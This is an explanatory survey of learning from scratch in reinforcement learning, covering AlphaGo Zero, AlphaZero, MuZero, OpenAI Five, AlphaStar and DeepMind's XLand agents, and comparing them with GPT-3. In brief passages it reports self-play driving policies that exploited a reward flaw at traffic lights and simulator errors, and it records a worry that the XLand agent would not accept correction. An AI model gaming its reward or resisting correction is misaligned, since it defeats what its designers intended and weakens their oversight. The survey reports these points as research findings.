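# Reinforcement learning from scratch as a route to general AI, and why it lost ground after GPT-3

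## What learning from scratch means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. An agent that learns from scratch starts with random settings, with no records of how people do the task and nothing inherited from a network that learned from such records. Until about 2020 this approach was a leading hope for general AI. The London laboratory DeepMind used it to reach superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi in 2017. Its *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) presented an agent, trained in computer-generated 3D worlds, that could play many different games "without needing human interaction data".

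By then the field was moving away from learning from scratch. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI had published GPT-3, a network that learned by predicting human text. Most effort soon went into such models, and reinforcement learning returned mainly as a second stage of their training. The from-scratch programmes may have lost ground because general ability needs human data, or because training on human text was cheaper in those years, in which case events could have gone otherwise. The answer affects whether AI for science and mathematics can still learn without human data, and it matters for proposals to build powerful AI that has no knowledge of how people think.

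### Reward, policy and value

*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the basic loop. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, which may be a game, a simulator or a machine in a factory, and picks an action. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. In the survey's example, an agent in state 65 has four possible actions. It takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and moves to state 15. There it takes action 1, receives a reward of −4 and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time it receives a reward of 5 and moves to state 44. The same action in the same state had a different result because the environment involves chance, so the agent has to learn what tends to happen.

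The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ at 0.9, the three steps in the example add up to 7 − 3.6 + 4.05, or 7.45. Estimates of value matter most where reward comes late. A chess program gets no reward until the game ends, but if it can estimate its chances from a middle-game position, it can use that estimate to choose its moves.

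After each action, the agent receives a reward but isn't told which action would have been best, so it has to find out by exploring. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a player who has a fixed number of pulls on a row of slot machines, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. A machine that has paid out on six of ten pulls looks good, but one that lost on its only pull may be better, and the player can find out only by trying it more. Such experiments are more useful when the player has more pulls left.

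Exploration is hardest for an agent that knows nothing. It may wander at random without ever coming near the goal, and then it has no reward to learn from. Self-play eases this problem in competitive games because the agent plays against a copy of itself. Both are equally weak at the start, so even an untrained agent wins some of the time.

### Predicting the next token

A language model in pretraining, by contrast, learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to minimize the average of −log p(next token | text so far), where the next token is the one that actually follows in the text. The model doesn't need to explore, because each token in the training text supplies a correct answer.

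Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) applied this recipe at a new scale in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Their model, GPT-3, has 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model that uses all its weights on every token. They trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the mix came from a filtered web crawl, 22% from a more selective web collection, and the rest from two collections of books and English Wikipedia.

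The result that mattered for reinforcement learning was that GPT-3, once trained, could use examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, to do a task better. In one test, Brown and colleagues inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 got 8% right with only an instruction, 45% after one worked example and 67% after a hundred, all without any change to its weights. Given a definition of the invented word "Burringo", a car that accelerates fast, it wrote a sentence about a father who drives his Burringo to work. But it almost never restored a word spelled backwards, however many examples it had, and it got only about a tenth of five-digit additions right.

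Brown and colleagues described this as a form of meta-learning, in which training on a very broad body of text had produced a system that adapts to a new task given in its input. They left open whether the model learns the task on the spot or recognises something from its training, though they leaned towards learning for the scrambled words, since such strings are unlikely to be common on the web. Either way, GPT-3 had a version of the quick adaptation to unfamiliar tasks that DeepMind wanted from its agents in generated worlds, without ever having acted in an environment.

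### The phrase "tabula rasa"

Researchers often describe learning from scratch as learning *tabula rasa*, Latin for a blank slate. The phrase became a slogan in 2017. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), which introduced the Go program AlphaGo Zero, uses it in its first sentence to name a long-standing goal of the field. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) also uses it to describe AlphaZero, which applied much the same self-play method to chess, shogi and Go.

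The phrase had been used earlier, as a warning. Kaelbling and colleagues concluded in 1996 that to solve highly complex problems "we must give up *tabula rasa* learning techniques" and build in helpful bias. In all the practical applications they reviewed, designers had to add their own knowledge. In backgammon, a program that learned by self-play from a nearly raw description of the board played respectably, but below professional standard. With hand-made features added to its input, the program came close to the best human players.

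AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, had learned first from human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, saw no human games and beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0 after three days of training.

By 2022 the phrase was again a term of criticism, but its meaning had shifted. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues used it for the practice of training a new agent for each experiment and discarding what earlier agents had learned. They thought this was wasteful and shut out researchers who didn't work in rich laboratories. They estimated that repeating the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would cost several million dollars. They also noted that large projects did not work this way. OpenAI trained its system for the video game Dota 2 over ten months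 while its engineers kept changing the code, and they transferred the old weights to each new version.

A system can therefore be *tabula rasa* in the 2017 sense but not in the 2022 sense. The Dota 2 system repeatedly inherited weights, but they came from earlier versions of itself that had learned by self-play. Whether inherited weights bring in human data depends on how the earlier system was trained.

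### Where human information gets in

Even AlphaZero started with some human information. It can enter a learning system at five places, and a label such as "no human data" usually rules out only the first two.

The most obvious form of human help is demonstrations, which are records of people doing the task. Even a few can help a lot. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies by self-play in simulation, with and without a penalty for straying from a policy that imitated 30 minutes of human driving. They tested the policies among replays of recorded human traffic. Adding the penalty cut at-fault collisions from 2.1% of test scenarios to 0.7%, but raised the share in which the policy left the road from 0.6% to 1.4%.

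Human information can also enter through pretrained weights, when training starts from a network that has already learned from human data. Reinforcement learning on language models works this way.

Someone also has to decide what the agent should attempt and what counts as success, which can take a lot of work outside board games. If the agent doesn't learn human conventions from data, designers have to write them into the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues note that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. By their count, Gigaflow, a self-play driving system that used no human driving data, needed nine separately tuned reward terms. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar method but fell short of Gigaflow's results. They traced part of the gap to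 policies that exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to halt at stop signs.

The simulator is the fourth way human knowledge can enter training. AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game and used them to look ahead. Cornelisse and colleagues trained one driving policy without demonstrations, but its training still used road maps, starting positions and destinations from logs of real traffic.

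Architecture and tuning are the last of the five entry points. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero received a network whose input and output match the grid of the board, and random exploration noise scaled to the typical number of legal moves. The table compares AlphaGo, AlphaZero and GPT-3 on all five entry points.

| Entry point | AlphaGo | AlphaZero | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Thousands of amateur and professional games | None | 300 billion tokens of mostly human text |
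| Pretrained weights | Self-play began from a network that imitated those games | None | None at the start; later systems build on weights like these |
| Tasks and rewards | Winning at Go | Win, draw or loss, with a limit on game length | Predicting the next token in texts that people selected |
| Simulator | Rules of Go | Rules of each game | None |
| Architecture and tuning | Two networks, some hand-made Go features | Board-shaped network, scaled noise | Transformer network; designers set size and learning rate |

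AlphaZero started with little human knowledge of chess. It was given the rules, which fit on a few pages and contain no advice on how to play well. The claim to have learned from scratch is therefore strong for board games, but weaker for driving, where designers can build much of what people know about the task into the reward and the maps.

### Human data and human models

What a system learns from does not fully determine what it ends up knowing about people. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay on AI safety, uses "human models" to mean models of human preferences, thinking or behaviour, and argues for more work on powerful AI that lacks them. It suggests, among other things, training AI in procedurally generated worlds, which are made by a program. It calls an AI trained this way "significantly less likely" to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Such an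 AI could still develop them, and one trained on human data might not.

A system can learn from human data without evidently modeling humans. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess network trained on positions from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess. The researchers discarded the players' moves and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained the network to predict those estimates. It plays fast games against people at grandmaster level. Unlike GPT-3, it was not rewarded for predicting what a person would do. It learned to predict a fact about chess, although some human influence remains because the positions are ones that people tend to reach.

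Driving is the opposite case. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, 2025) reports that Gigaflow's policy drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres among copies of itself without seeing any human data. The policy then beat the previous best systems in recorded real-world scenarios with human drivers, and its driving looked realistic compared with human references. A policy that copes with human traffic has some expectation of what the cars around it will do, and in that sense it has a limited model of human drivers. It is hard to say how much of this came from self-play and how much from the nine reward terms.

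Experiments with a cooking game, in which two players must coordinate to prepare dishes, suggest that such knowledge does not come automatically. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained without human data did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a simulated human partner, because they had settled on habits that only their copies shared. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse (2021) also used no human data, but trained an agent with a population of self-play agents, including earlier and less skilled versions of each. Paired with real people, this agent scored higher than agents that had trained with a model of human play, and people said they preferred it as a partner.

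## How agents mastered games without human games

Strong chess programs long judged positions using rules of thumb written by experts. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, no scientist found such rules that worked for Go, so Go programs had to learn from games how to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games it played against itself, and AlphaZero and, later, MuZero were developed from its method.

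### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. The network takes a position and the moves just before it, and returns a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Both outputs are useless before training.

To choose a move, the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position. Each pass of the search follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it hasn't looked at before. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move on the line. It makes 1,600 passes for each move it plays, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each step along a line, the search picks the move with the highest value of

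Q + cP√(ΣN)/(1 + N)

Q is the move's running average, and P is the probability that the network gives the move. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and ΣN is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c sets the weight on exploration. The term after the plus sign is a bonus that starts out larger for moves with a high P and shrinks as the search tries them more.

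Suppose c is 1 and there are two moves. Move A has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.6 and 10 tries. Move B has a Q of 0.48, a P of 0.3 and 2 tries. The tries total 12, and √12 is about 3.46. A scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 3.46/11, or about 0.69, and B scores 0.48 + 0.3 × 3.46/3, or about 0.83. The search therefore tries B, even though A has the better average and the higher probability. If the new position looks bad and B's average falls to 0.36, B's score drops to about 0.63 and the search goes back to A. If B's average stays at 0.48, the search tries B twice more before returning to A.

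After the last pass, the program chooses its move based on how often the search tried each one. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks a move at random, with probability proportional to its number of tries, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the move with the most tries.

Every position in a finished game then serves as a training example. It comes with the share of tries that each move received, written π, and the result of the game for the player to move, written z. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

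l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's forecast and p its move probabilities. The term (z − v)² measures the error in the forecast. The term −πᵀ log p is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's choices. If the search gave 70% of its tries to a move the network had put at 20%, training raises the 20%. The term c‖θ‖² keeps the weights small, and its c is a different constant from the one in the search.

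The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. Once the network has learned to imitate the search, the next search starts from better guesses and improves on those. The rules of Go determine who wins each game, so when the network misjudges positions, its forecasts of the winner turn out wrong. To avoid replacing a network with a weaker one, DeepMind had each new version play 400 games against the best one so far and adopted it only if it won more than 55%.

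### How much the human games had mattered

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours, it was already stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, and it beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

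*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* also describes what the program learned during training. After three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. It later discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and came to prefer some previously unknown variations. But it was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn early.

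The 100–0 score against the older AlphaGo exaggerates what self-play achieved, since AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When DeepMind trained several network designs on the same games, switching to a more modern design added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added around 600 more. Master, which also lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero, is a fairer comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm but started from human games and used some hand-made features.

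DeepMind also trained a network of the new design only to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted these moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training.

Search still made the network much stronger after it was fully trained, raising its Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185. Without search, it was rated slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

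### AlphaZero: one method for three games

AlphaGo Zero's training still relied on two facts about Go. Rotating or reflecting the board gives an equivalent position, so DeepMind could turn each position into eight training examples, and every game ended in a win or a loss. Chess lacks both properties, because pawns move only forward and many games are draws. Silver, Hubert and colleagues therefore stopped using symmetry and counted a draw as 0 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). They also dropped AlphaGo Zero's contests between old and new networks and kept updating one network instead.

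The resulting program, AlphaZero, trained for about 9 hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go, using thousands of specialised chips. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

Stockfish ran on ordinary processors and AlphaZero on chips built for neural networks, so their hardware was not equal. But AlphaZero won while examining far fewer positions, about 60,000 a second against Stockfish's 60 million. It still won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and it also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings.

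*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that game-playing software can be both general and strong. That is true of the method, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play shogi.

### MuZero: planning without a rulebook

For every move that AlphaZero's search considered, a perfect simulator of the game worked out the next position, listed the legal replies and checked whether the game was over. Many tasks outside board games have no such simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced it with a world model, a learned predictor of what will follow from the agent's actions. Their program, MuZero, learns three functions:

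s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns what the agent has observed, such as recent boards or screens, into a set of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The prediction function f gives move probabilities and a value for any hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network does for a board. To evaluate a line of two moves, MuZero applies h once to the current position, then g once for each move, and then f to the final hidden state.

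All three functions train together on records of MuZero's own play. Training starts from some moment in a game and runs g through the next five actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares MuZero's predictions with three targets:

- The move probabilities should match the choices that the search made at that point.
- The value should match the final result in a board game. In Atari video games it should match the points from the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what comes later.
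- The reward should match the points that the agent actually received.

The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a chessboard or a screen. It can leave out anything that doesn't help with these predictions, such as the background of a video game.

MuZero thus no longer needed to be given the effect of an imagined move, the legal moves in imagined positions, or a signal that an imagined game had ended. It still received the legal moves in the actual position, and the game software still carried out its real moves and determined the winner. Schrittwieser and colleagues' description of MuZero as playing "without any knowledge of the game rules" is therefore slightly too strong.

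MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. In Go, its learned model still worked well in searches a hundred times longer than those used in training.

The 57 Atari games were a different test because the agent sees only the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, MuZero's median score was 2,041%. The best earlier agent, which did not plan ahead, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. Planning helped less than in Go. Longer searches stopped improving the score at around 100 passes, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

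Despite its median score, MuZero also did worse than the human tester in six games. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 0 where the human scored 4,753. Random play also scores 0 there, so the game is a hard case of the exploration problem. Two earlier reinforcement learning agents had scored over 2,000 points, but MuZero's planning did not help it find the first reward.

### Dota 2: self-play with hand-made rewards

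In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and a game takes roughly 80 to 150 moves. In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five characters fight over a map that is mostly hidden from each side. A match lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions for an agent that acts several times a second. OpenAI's system for the game, OpenAI Five, used a neural network with a memory of earlier events to pick actions directly, without tree search. Training made an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. The system played 80% of its training games against its current self and the rest against older versions.

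When OpenAI announced its Dota 2 system in 2018, it wrote that the agents used "no human data", as NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision* reported. This was almost literally true. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) name one exception, which is that they randomly varied the items heroes bought during training and took the replacements from those people usually buy.

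Much more human knowledge came in through the reward. Each hero gained 5 points for a win and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 point for dying and 0.15 for every second in the wrong part of the map. Destroying one of the enemy's towers earned between 2.25 and 4.5 points. Team members set these numbers at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game. They also wrote fixed scripts for buying items and choosing which abilities to improve.

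Berner and colleagues tested how much the extra rewards mattered by training a smaller agent on wins and losses alone. It learned much more slowly, but reached a rating of 155 on a scale where random play rates 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. A hand-written program that could beat beginners rated about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that played the world champions rated 254. Wins and losses alone were therefore enough for real progress, but the test was too small to show whether they would have been enough for championship play.

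OpenAI Five beat the world champions, team OG, by two games to none in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. But it could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI (2019) had tried training it with up to 25, but it improved too slowly to reach professional level in time for the match.

Berner and colleagues trained a second agent from random weights on the final version of the game and code, to test whether OpenAI Five had needed the weights carried over from earlier versions. After two months of training, with about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, the new agent won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Reusing weights had saved time while the project was changing, but it was not necessary for reaching that level of skill.

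### StarCraft II: starting from human replays

DeepMind took a different approach to StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds an economy and an army. At every step the agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) why an agent that has learned to fight with ground units struggles to learn to use aircraft through self-play. If it starts to build aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so training steers it away from them. Using them well requires a precise plan carried out over thousands of steps, which random exploration is very unlikely to find.

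AlphaStar therefore began by learning to imitate players from the top 22%, using 971,000 of their recorded games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. It then improved by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning. Even at this stage, training penalized it for straying from the policy that imitated people, and in some games gave it an extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game.

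AlphaStar trained against opponents from what Vinyals and colleagues call a league. StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through strategies without improving. The league kept old versions as opponents and added agents trained specifically to find weaknesses in the main ones. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 players, and the final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players.

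Vinyals and colleagues also measured how much the human games contributed, using a simpler set-up with one map and shorter training. A player that never acts has a rating of 0.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| As above, with the penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| As above, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

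Without human data, the StarCraft agent was weaker than the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, which was rated 418 points. Without the penalty that kept the agent close to human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation. So human games guided exploration throughout training, whereas in Go they had only provided a head start. Longer training or a more detailed reward might have helped, so the test doesn't rule out learning StarCraft through self-play alone.

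OpenAI Five suggests this as well, though the two games are too different for a strict comparison. Both projects used human knowledge to overcome the difficulty of exploring. OpenAI's engineers wrote that knowledge into rewards and scripts, while AlphaStar learned it from recordings of human games. The recordings allowed AlphaStar to play the full game without a script for what to build.

### What the method required

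None of these agents could carry its skill over to another game. MuZero needed a new training run for each of the 57 Atari games, even though many of them involve similar shooting and dodging. DeepMind later tried to overcome this in its XLand project by training one agent on a great many games.

The method also needs a clear reward. In a game, a program can use the rules to determine the winner, but there is no rule for determining whether an agent has succeeded at a task such as writing a useful report.

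The agents needed an enormous amount of practice. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames for each Atari game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play, and OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota 2. OpenAI acknowledged that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". Reusing data did not solve the problem in Dota 2, where training took about twice as long in early tests if the system used each piece of data two or three times.

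The amount of practice could be reduced, though. A version of MuZero that went back over old games with its latest network used a hundredth of the frames and still reached a median of 731%. Even that meant more than five weeks of play for a single Atari game. OpenAI also pointed out that it had trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block with a robotic hand, and that the policy then worked on a real hand. But training in simulation works only if someone can build a simulator close enough to the real task.

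## How XLand and the Adaptive Agent sought generality

In July 2021 DeepMind published XLand, a project that trained a single agent on hundreds of thousands of games and then tested it on games it had never played. DeepMind argued that earlier agents had stayed narrow largely because they had too few tasks to train on. A program generated XLand's games because there were too many for people to write by hand.

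### Worlds, games and co-players

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines an XLand task as a combination of a world, a game and co-players. The world is a walled 3D landscape with floors at several heights and ramps between them. It contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Each player carries either a freezing device, which holds an object still for five seconds, or a tagging device, which removes an object or player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting point.

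The game gives each player a goal, which combines simple statements about the world using "and", "or" and "not". The statements concern physical relations, such as whether one thing is near another or whether a player is holding or can see it. A typical goal has the form

g = (φ₁ and φ₂) or (φ₂ and φ₃ and φ₄)

where each φ is a statement that is either true or false at a given moment. Suppose φ₁ is "I am holding a purple sphere", φ₂ is "I am near a yellow sphere", φ₃ is "I can see an opponent" and φ₄ is "the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere". The player can then meet the goal in two ways, one for each bracket. It receives a reward of 1 at every step when all the statements in at least one bracket are true, and 0 otherwise. A task lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so no score can exceed 900.

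Familiar games such as hide and seek fit this scheme. The seeker's goal is "I can see the opponent" and the hider's goal is "the opponent cannot see me". Stooke and colleagues calculate that about 200 basic statements, with up to three options per goal, give XLand more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. Many differ only slightly, which the designers wanted because it let training move gradually from one game to the next.

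The other agents in the world, called co-players, can change what a player should do. If two players each have the goal of holding either of two spheres, each should usually go for the nearer one. But if the co-player tags its rival on sight, the player may do better to stay hidden or tag first.

The agent receives an image from its own viewpoint, information about any object it is holding, and its own goal. It doesn't receive the other players' goals or even its own reward. To find out whether it has succeeded, it has to compare what it sees with its goal.

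### Four layers of training

An agent with random weights can learn little from most XLand tasks, because many are so hard that it never gets a reward and others are so easy that it gets one whatever it does. Stooke and colleagues therefore added three processes to ordinary reinforcement learning that chose the tasks and the agents.

The core of the training was a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusted the network's weights to raise its expected reward. The designers built the network around the logical form of the goals. When a goal had several options, the network estimated the value of each one and shifted its attention to the most promising. In one test, the agent picked up a black pyramid to put it on an orange floor. On the way it saw a yellow sphere, and its estimate for another option, placing the pyramid near a yellow sphere, rose sharply, so it took the pyramid to the sphere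 instead.

The next layer filtered the tasks. Before using a new task for training, the system had the agent play it ten times, and had a control policy that acts at random play it ten times too. The task then had to pass three checks, whose thresholds could change during training. With example values that Stooke and colleagues give, the checks are:

- The random policy averages less than 5 points.
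- The agent beats the random policy by more than 2 points in all ten attempts.
- The agent never scores more than 450 points.

A task passes if, for example, the random policy averages 1 point and the agent scores between 40 and 300 each time. If the agent scores 0 in a few attempts, the task is still too hard and fails the second check. If it scores 500 even once, the task is too easy. As the agent improves, tasks that were too hard begin to pass, and old ones become too easy and drop out.

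The worlds came partly from a similar process. A program made small changes to existing landscapes and tested each new one with a separate agent that only had to find a particular object. The program kept a landscape if the agent succeeded at least once in 100 attempts but less than half the time. The landscapes became harder to cross as that agent improved.

The third layer, population-based training, tuned the thresholds. The system trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and regularly compared them on a separate set of tasks. When one agent was clearly better, the system copied its weights and thresholds over those of the weaker agent, with small random changes. In later stages, the better agent had to score at least as well at several points in the distribution of scores, including the 10th percentile and the median, so an agent could not win by excelling at a few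 games and failing the rest.

Finally, DeepMind repeated the process for five generations. Each generation started with fresh networks, which first learned to imitate the previous generation's best agent and then trained further by reinforcement learning. The best agents from earlier generations also served as co-players. As with OpenAI Five, each generation inherited only what earlier ones had learned from scratch.

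The first two generations used an unusual reward: after an agent met its goal, it earned its next reward by undoing the goal, then by meeting it again, and so on. This encouraged it to handle objects and change its surroundings. With the ordinary reward, an agent has less reason to experiment once its goal might already be met, because it could lose points. After two generations the best agent earned some reward in 91% of the test tasks, but its scores were often low, so the last three generations switched to the ordinary reward.

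Stooke and colleagues tested how much these additions mattered. With the task filter and the unusual reward, agents earned some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. With neither, they learned nothing useful. In a later stage of training, removing population-based training lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 20%, replacing the special network lowered it by a further 30% or so, and removing the task filter cut it by about 65%. So besides a huge supply of games, the agent needed a curriculum, a rule for choosing which games to train on next.

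### What the XLand agent could do

Each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps, or roughly 850 years of play. According to DeepMind, it played 3.4 million different tasks, made up of about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. On tasks kept out of training, the final agent took part in 94% and reached a median normalised score of 110%, according to DeepMind's chart. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures, 95% and 112%.

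"Taking part" means earning a reward in at least one of the 900 steps, a modest standard. Stooke and colleagues found that the agent met it in every test task that a person could solve. Most of the tasks it failed required something impossible, such as making an unwilling opponent hold an object.

Because different games allow very different rewards, Stooke and colleagues normalised the agent's score in each game, dividing its reward by that of the best mixture of reference agents they had already trained. If the best mixture could expect 200 points in a game and the new agent 220, the agent's normalised score would be 110%. A median of 110% doesn't mean that the agent played better than people or came close to perfect play. The reference agents included ones that did nothing, ones that acted at random and ones trained on simpler versions of the tasks, so the best mixture may not have been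 very hard to beat.

Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 test tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The final agent averaged 585 out of 900 points on them. Some of its behaviour looked resourceful. In one task it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp, a situation the world generator never produced in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. In another task it had to put a purple cube near both a black and a yellow cube while keeping those two apart. It moved the cubes around for most of a minute and stopped when it reached a correct arrangement.

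It is hard to tell how well the agent understood what it was doing. DeepMind acknowledged that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental", although they occurred consistently. The agent failed at tasks that required several ramps. It also fell into chasms it could not escape, having trained only in worlds without such traps. When it had to lead another player to a particular floor, it never tried to find out how that player would react, even though the player was programmed to follow it.

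Brief extra training could fix some of these failures. Stooke and colleagues trained the agent for 100 million more steps on each of several of the hand-written tasks, which took about 30 minutes. They measured the results as a share of 900 points, although even a perfect player would often score below 900 because it takes time to reach the right objects.

| Agent | Average share of 900 points |
|---|---|
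| New agent, trained on the task for 30 minutes | 9% |
| XLand agent, without extra training | 39% |
| XLand agent, after 30 minutes of extra training | 77% |

In most of these tasks the new agent never earned a reward, while the XLand agent even learned to lead the other player to the right floor. The comparison includes only the extra half hour, not the 200 billion steps that the XLand agent had already taken. Still, those steps had taught it skills that it could reuse. Language models also need a lot of compute for general training and much less for later adaptation, but XLand's general training used no human data.

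### How forecasters and safety researchers reacted

In an August 2021 summary quoted by the blogger afairless in *What I Read* (2021), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn credited XLand with "an entirely unprecedented level of generality" for a reinforcement learning agent. 1a3orn thought that DeepMind had achieved this by combining known techniques well, and that more computation would bring further progress. But 1a3orn also guessed that the agent was considerably less intelligent than a mouse, and gave it less credit for switching between options because its designers had built the comparison of options into its network.

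Kokotajlo, who wrote about when human-level AI might arrive, was more alarmed. In *DeepMind*, a post that shared the announcement on the discussion site LessWrong, Kokotajlo compared the XLand agent with GPT-1, the first model in the series that led to GPT-3, and saw it as a proof of concept for general AI that pursues goals. Kokotajlo expected an agent as important as GPT-3 after two more papers and perhaps a hundred or a thousand times the computation.

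Others in these discussions doubted that the test tasks were as new as they seemed, because the agent had practised with the same physics, the same body and the same kinds of object in every training task. One critic argued that only the parts of a task that had not appeared repeatedly in training should count as evidence of fast learning. A researcher who had trained simpler agents in randomised worlds objected that realistic worlds are hard to build, that agents tend to exploit errors in simulators, and that an agent that starts with nothing has to work out every aspect of the world for itself. This researcher thought such agents would almost certainly need prior knowledge, perhaps from a pretrained model.

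The way the agent receives its goals also raised safety concerns. One reader welcomed it as a step towards agents that follow human instructions, but said this agent seemed to use the goal only to work out how to earn reward, so the approach would not produce agents that accept correction. The researcher who had objected to the cost also thought human values would be hard to express in such a limited goal language.

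### Hidden rules and repeated trials

DeepMind took its next major step in January 2023 with the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, introduced in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023). Unlike the first XLand agent, which had to do well on its first attempt at a new task, AdA could try the task several times and learn from the results within minutes, without any change to its weights.

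This required tasks that no agent could solve reliably at first sight. Bauer and colleagues added "production rules", which transform objects when a condition is met. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. The program could hide a whole rule, one of its objects or the relation that triggers it. It also added useless objects and dead-end rules, which can destroy something the agent needs, so an agent that triggers every rule it finds may make the task impossible to finish. The new version of XLand allowed at least 10⁴⁰ tasks.

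AdA learned by meta-reinforcement learning, in which training over many tasks teaches an agent how to adapt to a new one. Each task consisted of one to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds. After each trial the world returned to its starting state but the agent kept its memory, so if it had destroyed a necessary object in the first trial, it could avoid that mistake in the second. Training adjusted the weights to increase reward across a vast number of tasks, which favoured weights that made good use of memory. Unlike the first XLand agent, AdA also received its previous reward as an input, so it could learn what had worked.

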